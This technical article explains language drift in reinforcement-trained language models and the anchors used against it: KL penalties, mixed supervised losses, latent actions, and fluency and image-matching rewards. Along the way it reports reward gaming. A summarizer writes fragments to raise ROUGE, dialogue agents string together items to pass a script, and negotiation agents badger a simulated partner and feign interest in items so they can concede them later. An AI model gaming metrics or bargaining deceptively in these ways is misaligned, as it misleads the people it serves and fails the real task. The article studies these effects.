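# KL penalties and other anchors that keep reinforcement-trained language models close to human language

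## Why task rewards pull a model away from human language

Language drift is a shift in a language model's messages away from human usage while developers train it for a reward unrelated to language, such as points in a negotiation or a correct answer to a sum. It appears when a model that learned to write from human text is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries different outputs and receives a score for them. A well-known early case, from 2017, involved two small negotiating chatbots at Facebook. Large reasoning models now show something similar in the reasoning they write before an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, call the problem well documented but its causes poorly understood.

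Most defences anchor the model to something that already reflects human usage, such as a body of text or a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training began. The usual anchor in reinforcement learning is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model needs an anchor because of what its two stages of training change.

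### Learning to write, then learning to win

A language model is a probability distribution over the next word. Given a context and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A program draws one word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. (Real systems use tokens, which can be pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter for drift.) The probability of a whole message $m = w_1 \dots w_T$ in a context $c$ is the product of the steps:

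$$p_\theta(m \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}, c)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

The first stage is supervised training by maximum likelihood. Developers collect text that people wrote and adjust $\theta$ to make that text more probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}, c)$$

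If a person wrote "balls" after "I want the" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.1, the loss on the word is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.7 lowers the loss to about 0.36. Training makes a correction like this for every word in the text, so it pushes the model toward human wording in great detail.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents bargain over how to split a handful of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The model they trained by imitation wrote good English but was too willing to compromise, so they added a second stage in which the model bargains with a partner and the points it ends up with are its reward. Researchers call the model in this stage the policy, written $\pi$, meaning a distribution over what it says or does next.

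The method they used for this stage is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy writes a message $m$, the game returns a reward $r$, and the update moves the parameters in the direction

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(m \mid c)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes $m$ more probable. Lewis and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as the baseline $b$. A message becomes more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. Supervised training also works on the log-probability, but it raises the probability of what a person wrote, whereas REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever the model wrote if it scored above the baseline.

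Suppose a model can ask for the balls in three ways: "I'd like the balls", "balls please" and "balls balls balls". After the supervised stage, it gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It then happens to sample the third, the partner understands it, and $r - b$ equals 1. A single update with a deliberately oversized step (a learning rate of 1, applied to the model's raw scores) changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32, roughly tripling the probability of the worst English of the three.

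Nothing in this second stage refers back to the human text. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the pretraining corpus as a way to give the agents a reasonable initialization. Initialization determines where the agents start, but it does not keep them close to human language as training continues.

### The message is missing from the reward

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe the general situation as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees an observation $o$ and emits a message $m = s(o)$. The receiver reads the message and takes an action $a = r(m)$, and both get the reward $R(o, a)$. The message affects the reward only through the action, so if the sender replaces every word with another and the receiver reverses the replacement, the pair gets the same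 reward as before.

Even small games allow a huge number of such exchanges. In Lu and colleagues' toy game, objects have five properties with five possible values each, and the vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value. There are 25! ways to assign the words to the values, about 1.6 × 10²⁵, and a pair of agents that shares any one of them can get a perfect score. Only one of these assignments is the language the researchers started from. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) make the same point in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with an invented example in which, with no other constraint, "floopy globber" is a valid way to say "2 elephants and 1 lion".

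Agents that start without any human language have developed codes unlike it. In OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents with large vocabularies packed the whole of "red agent, go to blue landmark" into a single utterance. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained a speaker from scratch to tell a partner which of two pictures to pick. On the harder pairs, the partner picked correctly 98% of the time, while human listeners got 50%, which is chance.

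When a reward leaves wording free, a model that starts out in English can drift away from it, partly because nothing corrects random changes in its wording. If all three ways of asking for the balls worked equally well, the REINFORCE updates would average out to zero, and the policy would only jitter. But after a lucky streak for "balls balls balls", nothing would push the policy back. A partner that is also learning makes the drift worse. It adapts to whatever the policy has begun to say, so an odd phrase becomes easier to decode, earns slightly more reward, and becomes more common. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents led to divergence from human language, so they kept the partner fixed.

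Task rewards can also push a model steadily away from ordinary English, because words like "the" and "to" do little to help a partner choose the right action. Lee and colleagues trained a pair of translation models on a shared reward and found that the first model used the most frequent words much less than people do. They suggest it may do so because these words are of little help to its partner.

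The Facebook bots supply the standard specimen of a drifted message. *The Atlantic* published some of their exchanges in June 2017, and Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, reprinted them. The post's full title is one bot's whole turn, with "to me" eight times in a row. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a successful deal. "There was no reward to sticking to English language", Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in a remark that The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes. (The paper's own account is calmer than that headline. The researchers froze the partner and carried on.)

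It is less clear whether the repetition meant anything, since a message can drift far from English without becoming a new language. Digital Journal reports Batra's suggestion that an agent might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, which shows how such a code could work but isn't evidence that these bots had one. A Language Log post described the output as strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced from nonsense input, a resemblance that fits a network stuck in a loop at least as well as it fits a code. Lee and colleagues noticed a simpler cause of repetition in their own system, where the sender had no incentive to end a sentence and so tended to keep transmitting the same word.

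### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues used their guessing game to sort drift into three kinds. In the game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker gets +1 if the listener picks the right scene and −1 if not.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker trained on reward with no anchor produced "it is camping camping" and kept going. Lu and colleagues give a milder example, in which "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".

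Semantic drift occurs when a message no longer literally matches what it describes. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is grammatical but wrong, because it used "tree" for the ground. A translation model trained by Lee and colleagues came to use "punk" for "child". Sullivan and Koller show a recent example in a small model trained to solve school maths problems. Asked what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100, it wrote that $100 was the total cost of the dog, rather than the grooming, then subtracted the discount and gave the correct answer of $70.

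Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the speaker's trained partner takes a message to mean and what a human takes it to mean. For example, one of the speakers said "Mike has a hat" about a pair of scenes in which Mike had a hat in both. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one because the two models had learned to attach some extra meaning to the phrase, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. This kind of drift is hard to detect because the sentence is grammatical and true of its picture, so it passes checks on grammar and truth.

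The labels vary a little between papers. Lu and colleagues call their third kind of drift "functional drift", in which an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. The mismatch is between what the agent says and what it does, rather than between how two readers interpret the same words.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

To penalize drift, a developer needs a number for it. The usual one compares the policy with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the frozen model from before the reward training:

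$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{m} \pi(m) \ln \frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the policy gives a message divided by the probability that the reference gives it. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the messages the policy produces. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

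Suppose reward training has moved the policy's probabilities for the three earlier ways of asking for the balls to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Message | Reference | Policy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'd like the balls | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = −0.25 |
| balls please | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 |
| balls balls balls | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.08 |

The total is about 0.82 nats, and the phrase that the policy now overuses supplies all of the positive part.

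Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is called reverse KL. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is averaged over the reference model's messages and comes to about 0.70 nats for the same numbers.

Sullivan and Koller define drift as the forward KL divergence, from human language to the model. They study a single model, with no partner, that writes its working and then an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on the working, just as $R(o, a)$ didn't depend on the message. They prove that drift has no upper limit under this training. Supervised training on a fixed dataset does limit drift, because the dataset lies at a fixed distance from human language and training,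 as they model it, never worsens the model's fit to the dataset.

Drift measured by forward KL can have no upper limit even when a model writes fluent English. Forward KL rises sharply whenever the policy gives almost no probability to something a person might have said, so a policy that always said "I'd like the balls" would have infinite drift, even though the sentence is flawless English. But the reward also allows gibberish, since the policy constructed for the proof settles on the least human working available.

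They also say that the reward permits drift but does not by itself cause it. They tested three models, none above 1.5 billion parameters, on one set of maths problems. For two of the models, reward training made the working harder for other models to follow than supervised training did. The third, which could already solve much of the task before training, showed virtually no extra drift. This evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that the pull is strongest where the task requires something the pretrained model can't yet do.

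### Where an anchor can act

If the task reward ignores wording, human usage has to come from somewhere else. Developers can keep mixing human-written text into the training data, or add a fluency bonus or a KL penalty to the reward. They can also freeze the model, sample several candidate sentences from it and use the task score only to choose among them. In games that involve both moves and talk, they can keep the planner that selects the moves close to how people play. They can also train the link between words and things directly, for instance by scoring how well a message matches a picture. These methods address different kinds of drift. A fluency bonus discourages "camping camping" but doesn't help with "Mike has a hat", which is already fluent English.

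## Mixing supervised updates into reinforcement learning

The most direct way to keep a model near human language is to go on training it on human text while it learns from the reward. The developer adds the two objectives together and maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(m)\,] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,m^*) \sim D}[\,\ln \pi_\theta(m^* \mid c)\,]$$

The first term is the average reward of the messages that the policy writes. The second is the log-likelihood of human-written messages $m^*$ from a dataset $D$, weighted by $\mu$. Some systems instead alternate between a few reinforcement updates and one supervised update on human text. With small steps the two methods are nearly equivalent, because the number of supervised updates per reinforcement update, times the ratio of their step sizes, takes the place of $\mu$.

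### What the two gradients do to an odd sentence

Take "balls balls balls" again, and suppose that nobody in the dataset ever wrote it. To keep the algebra short, treat the model as a table with one raw score per message, which a formula called the softmax turns into probabilities. For a message $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the reward term pushes its score by $\pi_k(r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The likelihood term pushes it by $\mu(q_k - \pi_k)$, where $q_k$ is the message's share of the human data. If the data lacks the message, $q_k$ is zero and the total push is

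$$\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r - \mu)$$

So an odd sentence becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds the average by more than $\mu$. If it gets the same reward as ordinary English, any positive $\mu$ gradually makes it less likely. Training on the reward alone lacks this correction.

A sentence that earns much more than the average reward can still spread despite the supervised updates. For example, if "balls balls balls" earns 1, every other message earns 0, and $\mu = 0.3$, the phrase's probability rises to 0.7 and stops there, because the average reward is then 0.7, only 0.3 below the phrase's own. The other messages share the remaining 0.3 of the probability in the same proportions as in the human data. If $\mu$ is 1 or more, the phrase's probability falls to zero.

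The likelihood term lowers the odd sentence's probability only because probabilities have to sum to one. In this table, it lowers the probability of every unseen message at the same proportional rate, including good English. In a real network, sentences share parameters, so a supervised step on "I'd like the balls" probably also makes "I'd like the hats" more likely. How far this effect extends depends on the network and the data.

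### Translation and summarization

The first systems to mix supervised updates into reinforcement learning were designed to solve problems other than drift. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to fix exposure bias, which arises because a model in supervised training always predicts the next word after words that a person wrote. In use it has to continue its own words, and its mistakes accumulate. They also wanted to train directly on the scores used for testing, which were BLEU for translation and captions and ROUGE for summaries. Both scores count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference.

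REINFORCE failed from a random start because the model had to choose among roughly 10,000 words at every step and almost never produced anything worth rewarding. Adding a likelihood loss to the reward loss from the same random start didn't help either. MIXER instead begins with 20 to 25 passes through the data using only the likelihood loss. It then uses REINFORCE to train the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the likelihood loss for the words before them. Every five passes, REINFORCE extends to another two or three earlier words, until it covers the whole sentence.

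MIXER raised the ROUGE score on headline-writing from 13.01 to 16.22, and the BLEU score from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. But since the boundary ends up at the first word, training finishes with no supervised term. The only remaining anchor is the reward, which compares each output with something a person wrote, and this anchor is narrow. The headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, below the purely supervised model's 8.16, while training on BLEU gave 9.32.

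*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, a 2016 paper, found that MIXER was also very sensitive to how quickly its schedule moved the boundary and to the learning rate.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues trained a translation model on likelihood until it stopped improving, then switched to the sum of the expected reward and 0.017 times the log-likelihood for the rest of training. To compute the reward, they counted the runs of one to four words that a translation shared with the human one, and took the smaller of precision and recall. Even with a weight of 0.017, the likelihood term is comparable in size to the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. At the model's log perplexity of about 1.46 per word piece, a sentence of 25 pieces has a log-likelihood of about −36, which becomes about −0.6 after weighting.

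The extra stage raised English-French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 but did not improve English-German (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Wu and colleagues then asked bilingual raters to score 500 translations from 0 to 6, using ensembles of eight models. BLEU had risen from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They listed the small sample, the small BLEU gain and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality as possible reasons. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data. In this test, the mixture did no visible damage to the language, but the reward produced no improvement that the raters noticed.

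Neither of these papers tested what the likelihood term itself was doing for the prose. Paulus and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did. They worried that a model could game ROUGE without writing anything more readable, and they added the likelihood loss to prevent it:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

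"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" compares three summarizers, one trained on likelihood alone, one on the ROUGE-L reward alone and one on a mixture of the two. Training for the second and third started from the first model. Five crowd workers rated each summary of 100 news articles for readability and relevance on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

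| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model scored highest but wrote by far the worst prose. Its summary of a story about Formula 1 began well, with sentences close to the article's own, then broke into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The fragments still contain words from the reference summary, so the output scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44 for the mixed model's readable summary.

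This is about as clean a test of a supervised anchor as the early papers offer, because the two models share an architecture and reward and differ only in the added likelihood term. Adding the term lowered ROUGE-L by about 2 points, though by less than 0.2 on *New York Times* articles. It restored grammar, but a grammatical summary can still be false. The mixed model garbled a sentence about Hamilton and Rosberg, writing that Button was "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The supervised model made similar mistakes, so the reward isn't the cause, but imitating human summaries more closely evidently didn't prevent them.

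### Deal or No Deal

In all of these systems the reward compared the output with human text, but in the negotiation game of Lewis and colleagues it depended only on the deal reached.

They first collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of crowd workers. Both workers in a pair saw the same five to seven items, which were worth a total of 10 to each of them. The values were set so that the two workers could never both get everything they wanted. After the conversation, each worker entered the deal they thought they had made, and both got zero if the entries conflicted. They could also give up after ten turns, in which case both got zero.

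The reinforcement stage used 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the supervised model. One supervised update on the human dialogues followed every four reinforcement updates, with a learning rate of 0.5 for the supervised update and 0.1 for each reinforcement update. If the gradients had been equally large, the supervised update would have been slightly larger than the four reinforcement updates combined (0.5 against 0.4).

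They also tried a planning method they called rollouts. The model draws ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the best average outcome. It works with or without the reinforcement stage. In the table, the first number of each pair is the model's average score and the second is its partner's. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

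| Model | Against the supervised model | Against humans | Deals reached with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement, rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues say that their reinforcement-trained agents outperform the supervised ones in negotiations with humans, but this is true only of completed deals, where the reinforcement model averaged 6.4 points and the supervised model 6.2. With failed negotiations included, the reinforcement model did slightly worse, at 4.3 against 4.7. Its big gains came in negotiations with the supervised model, which was also its training partner. It had learned to repeat the same demand in new words until the simulated partner agreed, but people often preferred to walk away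 with nothing.

The language stayed fairly natural. Perplexity on human messages, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, or about 0.07 nats per word. The researchers add that some of this increase may reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse English. People could converse with all four models, and few seemed to realize that they were talking to a machine.

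The agents also changed how they used fluent English sentences, in odder ways. The model with both reinforcement and rollouts would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. In the human dialogues those words usually come at the end, when the other side has stopped bargaining, so Lewis and colleagues suggest the model may have learned that saying them makes an offer more likely to succeed. They also found that agents pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later.

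Lewis and colleagues say they interleaved supervised updates with reinforcement learning to stop the models diverging from human language. They report seeing divergence when they trained both agents at once, but they give no results for a run with the partner frozen and the supervised updates switched off.

### Choosing what to say instead of which words

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, returned to the same negotiation data with a different design. They split the model in two. An encoder reads the conversation $c$ and picks a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code into a sentence $x$:

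$$p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)$$

In latent action reinforcement learning, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, one part of the model chooses a code and a decoder turns it into a sentence. Their best codes consisted of ten symbols with twenty possible values each, giving about 10¹³ combinations. Supervised training on human dialogues teaches both parts together, without anyone labelling what the codes mean. The reinforcement stage then applies REINFORCE only to the choice of code and leaves the decoder unchanged, so the reward can alter what the agent expresses but not how the decoder puts it into English. Zhao and colleagues ran this stage with no supervised updates. For comparison, they trained an ordinary word-by-word model with four reinforcement updates to each supervised one, the ratio used in the original paper.

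| Negotiation model | Perplexity | Reward | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before reinforcement | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Word by word, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Latent actions, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

(Another table in the paper gives the first perplexity as 3.23, so one of the two figures is presumably a misprint.)

The word-by-word model got its high reward using only five different responses across all the test scenarios. It learned that the simulated partner would give in if it kept insisting on the hat and the ball. This happened despite the supervised updates, which fits the algebra above, where an exploit with a high enough reward outweighs a fixed pull toward the data. The latent-action model gained almost as much reward while using more than three times as many different responses as before, including questions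 about what its partner wanted.

Their second test used MultiWoz, a collection of about 10,000 human dialogues on tasks such as booking trains. A script computed the reward, which was the rate at which the agent supplied everything the user had asked for. The best word-by-word model was trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised updates, a comparison missing from the 2017 paper. Its success rate rose from 61% to 79%, while perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11 and BLEU fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The model had learned to string together train numbers, places and days, because the script only checked whether the right items appeared.

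The latent-action model reached the same 79% while its perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22, but its BLEU score still dropped from 19.1 to 12.8. Freezing the decoder keeps its parameters fixed, but optimizing for reward can still lead the encoder to produce codes that the decoder rarely or never received in training. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why a version with continuous codes was unstable, since nothing stops the encoder from producing codes for which the decoder's behaviour is undefined.

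### Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

By 2022 the same idea had a different job. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is a version of the large language model GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward comes from a second model, which OpenAI fitted to people's judgments of which of several answers was better. Training maximizes

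$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\ln \pi(x)]$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. The logarithm inside the first bracket is the KL penalty, which holds the policy near the supervised model it started from. The last term is the likelihood of text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement episode, about two million in all.

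The pretraining term was meant to preserve performance on public benchmarks, not to stop garbled output. Without it, the models got worse at several benchmarks, such as the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP, even as people came to prefer their answers. Mixing in pretraining gradients reduced the declines on every benchmark, though the finished model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.

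The researchers also tested whether they could reverse the losses by increasing $\beta$, the coefficient of the KL penalty already in place. On SQuADv2 and DROP, they found a value of $\gamma$ that reversed the losses while reducing the reward only slightly. Raising $\beta$ instead cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the two scores. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results.

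A likely explanation is that the two terms are computed on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference on answers to customers' prompts, so a larger $\beta$ mostly blocks changes that would raise the reward. The penalty does little to control how the model handles a DROP passage that never comes up in that training. The pretraining term is computed on a broad sample of other text, where the reward doesn't apply. That would also explain why adding it made little difference to how much people liked the answers.

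### Mixed losses in reasoning models

*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) describes the weighted sum as a now widely used objective for training large models to reason. The first term is the reward for a correct answer, and the second is the likelihood of an expert's worked solution. The aim of the supervised term has changed again, and it now supplies solutions the model can't find on its own. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model assumes the model already has some ability, since a model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce. The usual remedy, a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement stage, takes a lot of resources and careful tuning, so the paper proposes an algorithm that adjusts the ratio of the two losses during training.

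The other reason to mix in supervised updates is to prevent forgetting. *SRFT*, a 2025 paper on single-stage training, raises the concern that a separate reinforcement stage may erase some of what the model learned in the supervised stage. Its preliminary experiment found that adding the two losses together trained more efficiently than running them in sequence. Whether that advantage is general is disputed, and the main claim of *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is the opposite.

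These papers use the supervised loss to teach and preserve skills. It may also make the policy's reasoning readable if people wrote the solutions, but if another model wrote them, the loss trains the policy to write like that model, whether or not that is readable.

### Which data, and how much of it

A supervised update preserves the kind of language it trains on. Lewis and colleagues had thousands of human negotiations over the same items their agents would bargain for, and a new task would need a similar dataset for this defence to work. General text is easier to obtain, and it preserved general skills in InstructGPT, but it contains few examples of people negotiating over how to divide a set of items. Even a well-matched dataset has gaps where the reward encourages behaviour that is rare among people, as with the agents that said "Deal" and kept bargaining.

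Choosing the weight of the likelihood loss is a separate difficulty, because a value that works in one system doesn't necessarily work in another. Paulus and colleagues gave it about 0.0016 times the weight of the reward loss, while OpenAI used 27.8. The gap comes partly from differences in the units of the rewards and in how each system averages its losses.

Giving supervised updates any weight also reduces reward somewhat in exchange for better language. Zhao and colleagues plotted this tradeoff as a curve showing the best reward a model reached at any point in training while its perplexity stayed under a given limit. On MultiWoz, one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement updates was enough to make a word-by-word model produce ordinary sentences again, such as an offer to book the user a train ticket. It also lowered the highest reward the model could reach.

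## Rewards for fluency and for matching an image

Supervised updates need text that people wrote for much the same situation. A developer who lacks such text can train a separate model on other human data, freeze it, and use it to score the policy's messages. The score becomes part of the reward, so it also applies to messages that appear in no dataset. Lee and colleagues tested one such score that rewards a message for being likely English and another that rewards it for matching a photograph. The second is a form of grounding, which ties words to something outside language.

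### The translation game

Lee and colleagues built their game out of translation because it let them compare every message with what a person would have written. The game uses Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in English, French and German. One agent translates French into English and a second translates English into German. Each had first learned its half of the job from TED talks, so the messages between them started out as real English. A round of training has four steps:

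1. The first agent reads a French caption and samples an English message $m$.
2. The second agent reads only $m$ and assigns a probability $p_B(y \mid m)$ to the human German caption $y$.
3. A supervised update changes the second agent to make that probability higher.
4. REINFORCE updates the first agent, with $\ln p_B(y \mid m)$ as its reward.

The human English caption plays no part in training. The researchers kept it aside to measure drift, using BLEU. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes $p_n$, the share of the $n$-word runs in a text that also occur in the human reference. A repeated run counts only as often as the reference contains it. For a text of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

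$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The middle factor lowers the score of texts that are too short.

One human caption was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". The first agent, trained with both added scores, wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Leaving out punctuation, it matches the reference on 10 of 11 words, 7 of 10 pairs, 4 of 9 triples and 1 of 8 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of about 40 for a message that means the same thing. The agent trained on the task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then "table" five more times. No run of four words matches, so its score is zero. (Published scores pool the counts over a whole test set, so single zeros matter less.)

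The researchers also limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Without this limit, the first agent's repetitions alone would have lowered BLEU and hidden the changes in wording.

### The two added scores

The fluency score is the log-likelihood of the message under a language model that has only ever read English text:

$$R = \ln p_B(y \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \ln p_{LM}(m)$$

The image score comes from an image-caption retrieval model. This model learned from photographs with human captions to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared vector space. It can then estimate how well a message picks out the right photograph:

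$$R = \ln p_B(y \mid m) + \beta_G \ln p_G(\text{image} \mid m)$$

Neither translator sees the photograph, which affects training only through this number. One reward can also combine the two terms. The table gives averages over three runs, with English BLEU measuring drift and German BLEU measuring task success.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
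| First agent frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency score (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and both scores (Wikipedia text) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task reward and fluency score (COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward and both scores (COCO captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

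With the task reward alone, German improved by 8 points while English lost 15. Most of the German gain didn't require the English to drift. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, German still rose by 6 points, presumably because the second agent was adapting to captions after training on talks.

Adding the scores improved the German as well as the English, whereas the summarizers and dialogue agents in the previous section lost some reward by staying close to human text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two scores confine the agents to a smaller and more stable set of possible languages. Even with the added scores, the agents that passed through English scored nearly 3 points lower than a model trained to translate French directly into German, which reached 30.73.

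### Which words came back

Training on the task reward made the first agent avoid common words. Adding the fluency score overcorrected for this, and the agent used frequent tokens more than people do. It especially overused quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. With both scores, word frequencies stayed closest to those of the pretrained model.

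Repetition followed a similar pattern. The ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens was 0.91 in human captions, 0.65 under the task reward alone, 0.78 with the fluency score added, and 0.84 with both.

Lee and colleagues also took sentences from TED talks and checked how often the agent produced a word that the human translation contained. The fluency score more than doubled this rate for full stops and for "to". For adjectives, it lowered the rate from 0.32 to 0.21, and adding the image score raised it to 0.33. The rate for verbs barely changed with the fluency score (0.17 to 0.18) and rose to 0.26 with both scores.

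A fluency reward can lead an agent to drop adjectives. For a photograph of an old man in a black jacket, the agent trained with the fluency score wrote "a old man in a jacket", and the German translation also left out the colour. Every word adds a negative number to a sentence's log-likelihood, so leaving out an optional word usually raises the fluency score. If the language model gives "black" a probability of 0.02 after "in a", including the word lowers the score by about 3.9 nats before weighting. An image score can offset that reduction, because "black jacket" fits the photograph better than "jacket".

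The clearest change of meaning came from one of the agents trained on the task reward alone. In 35 captions whose English version contained "child", it wrote "punk" 15 times. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have made the connection during the game. For "a child sitting on a rock formation", the message was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent translated it into exactly the German a person had written. The researchers also saw some word swaps of this kind in agents trained with the fluency score, but found none in agents trained with both the fluency and image-matching scores.

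Fluency was also a poor guide to drift. The agent trained with only the fluency score had a lower English BLEU than the agent trained with both scores, even though its messages were slightly more likely under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. A developer who monitored only likelihood would have chosen the agent that had drifted further.

### How much the pictures contributed

The task reward lowered the first agent's English BLEU by 14.8 points. A language model trained on COCO captions recovered 12.7 of those points, or 86%, without using images, while the Wikipedia model and the image score together recovered only 76%. For this task, the kind of text mattered more than the amount. English BLEU was 23.60 with a model trained on Wikipedia and two sets of captions together, lower than with a model trained on either set of captions alone.

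The image score still improved results with each of the four language models that Lee and colleagues tried, by about 2.0 points with the Wikipedia model and 1.1 to 1.2 with the others. These gains are modest compared with the variation between runs. With the Wikipedia model, the standard deviation was 1.25 points without the image score and 1.91 with it. The researchers report a statistically significant difference in every case, but their test compared sentences from one median run with the image score and one without, so it is weak evidence of how another run would turn out. The retrieval model had itself learned from human captions, so some of its contribution may have come from their wording.

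BLEU also makes it hard to judge the image score alone, which raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain to BLEU's focus on surface form. In their invented example, "a pair of elephants and a large feline" is an acceptable way to say "2 elephants and 1 lion", but it would get a BLEU of zero because the two share no run of three words. So the agent with only the image score may have kept more of the meaning than BLEU measured. Clearly, though, its English was far from human wording, and the retrieval model gave it too little incentive to write proper sentences.

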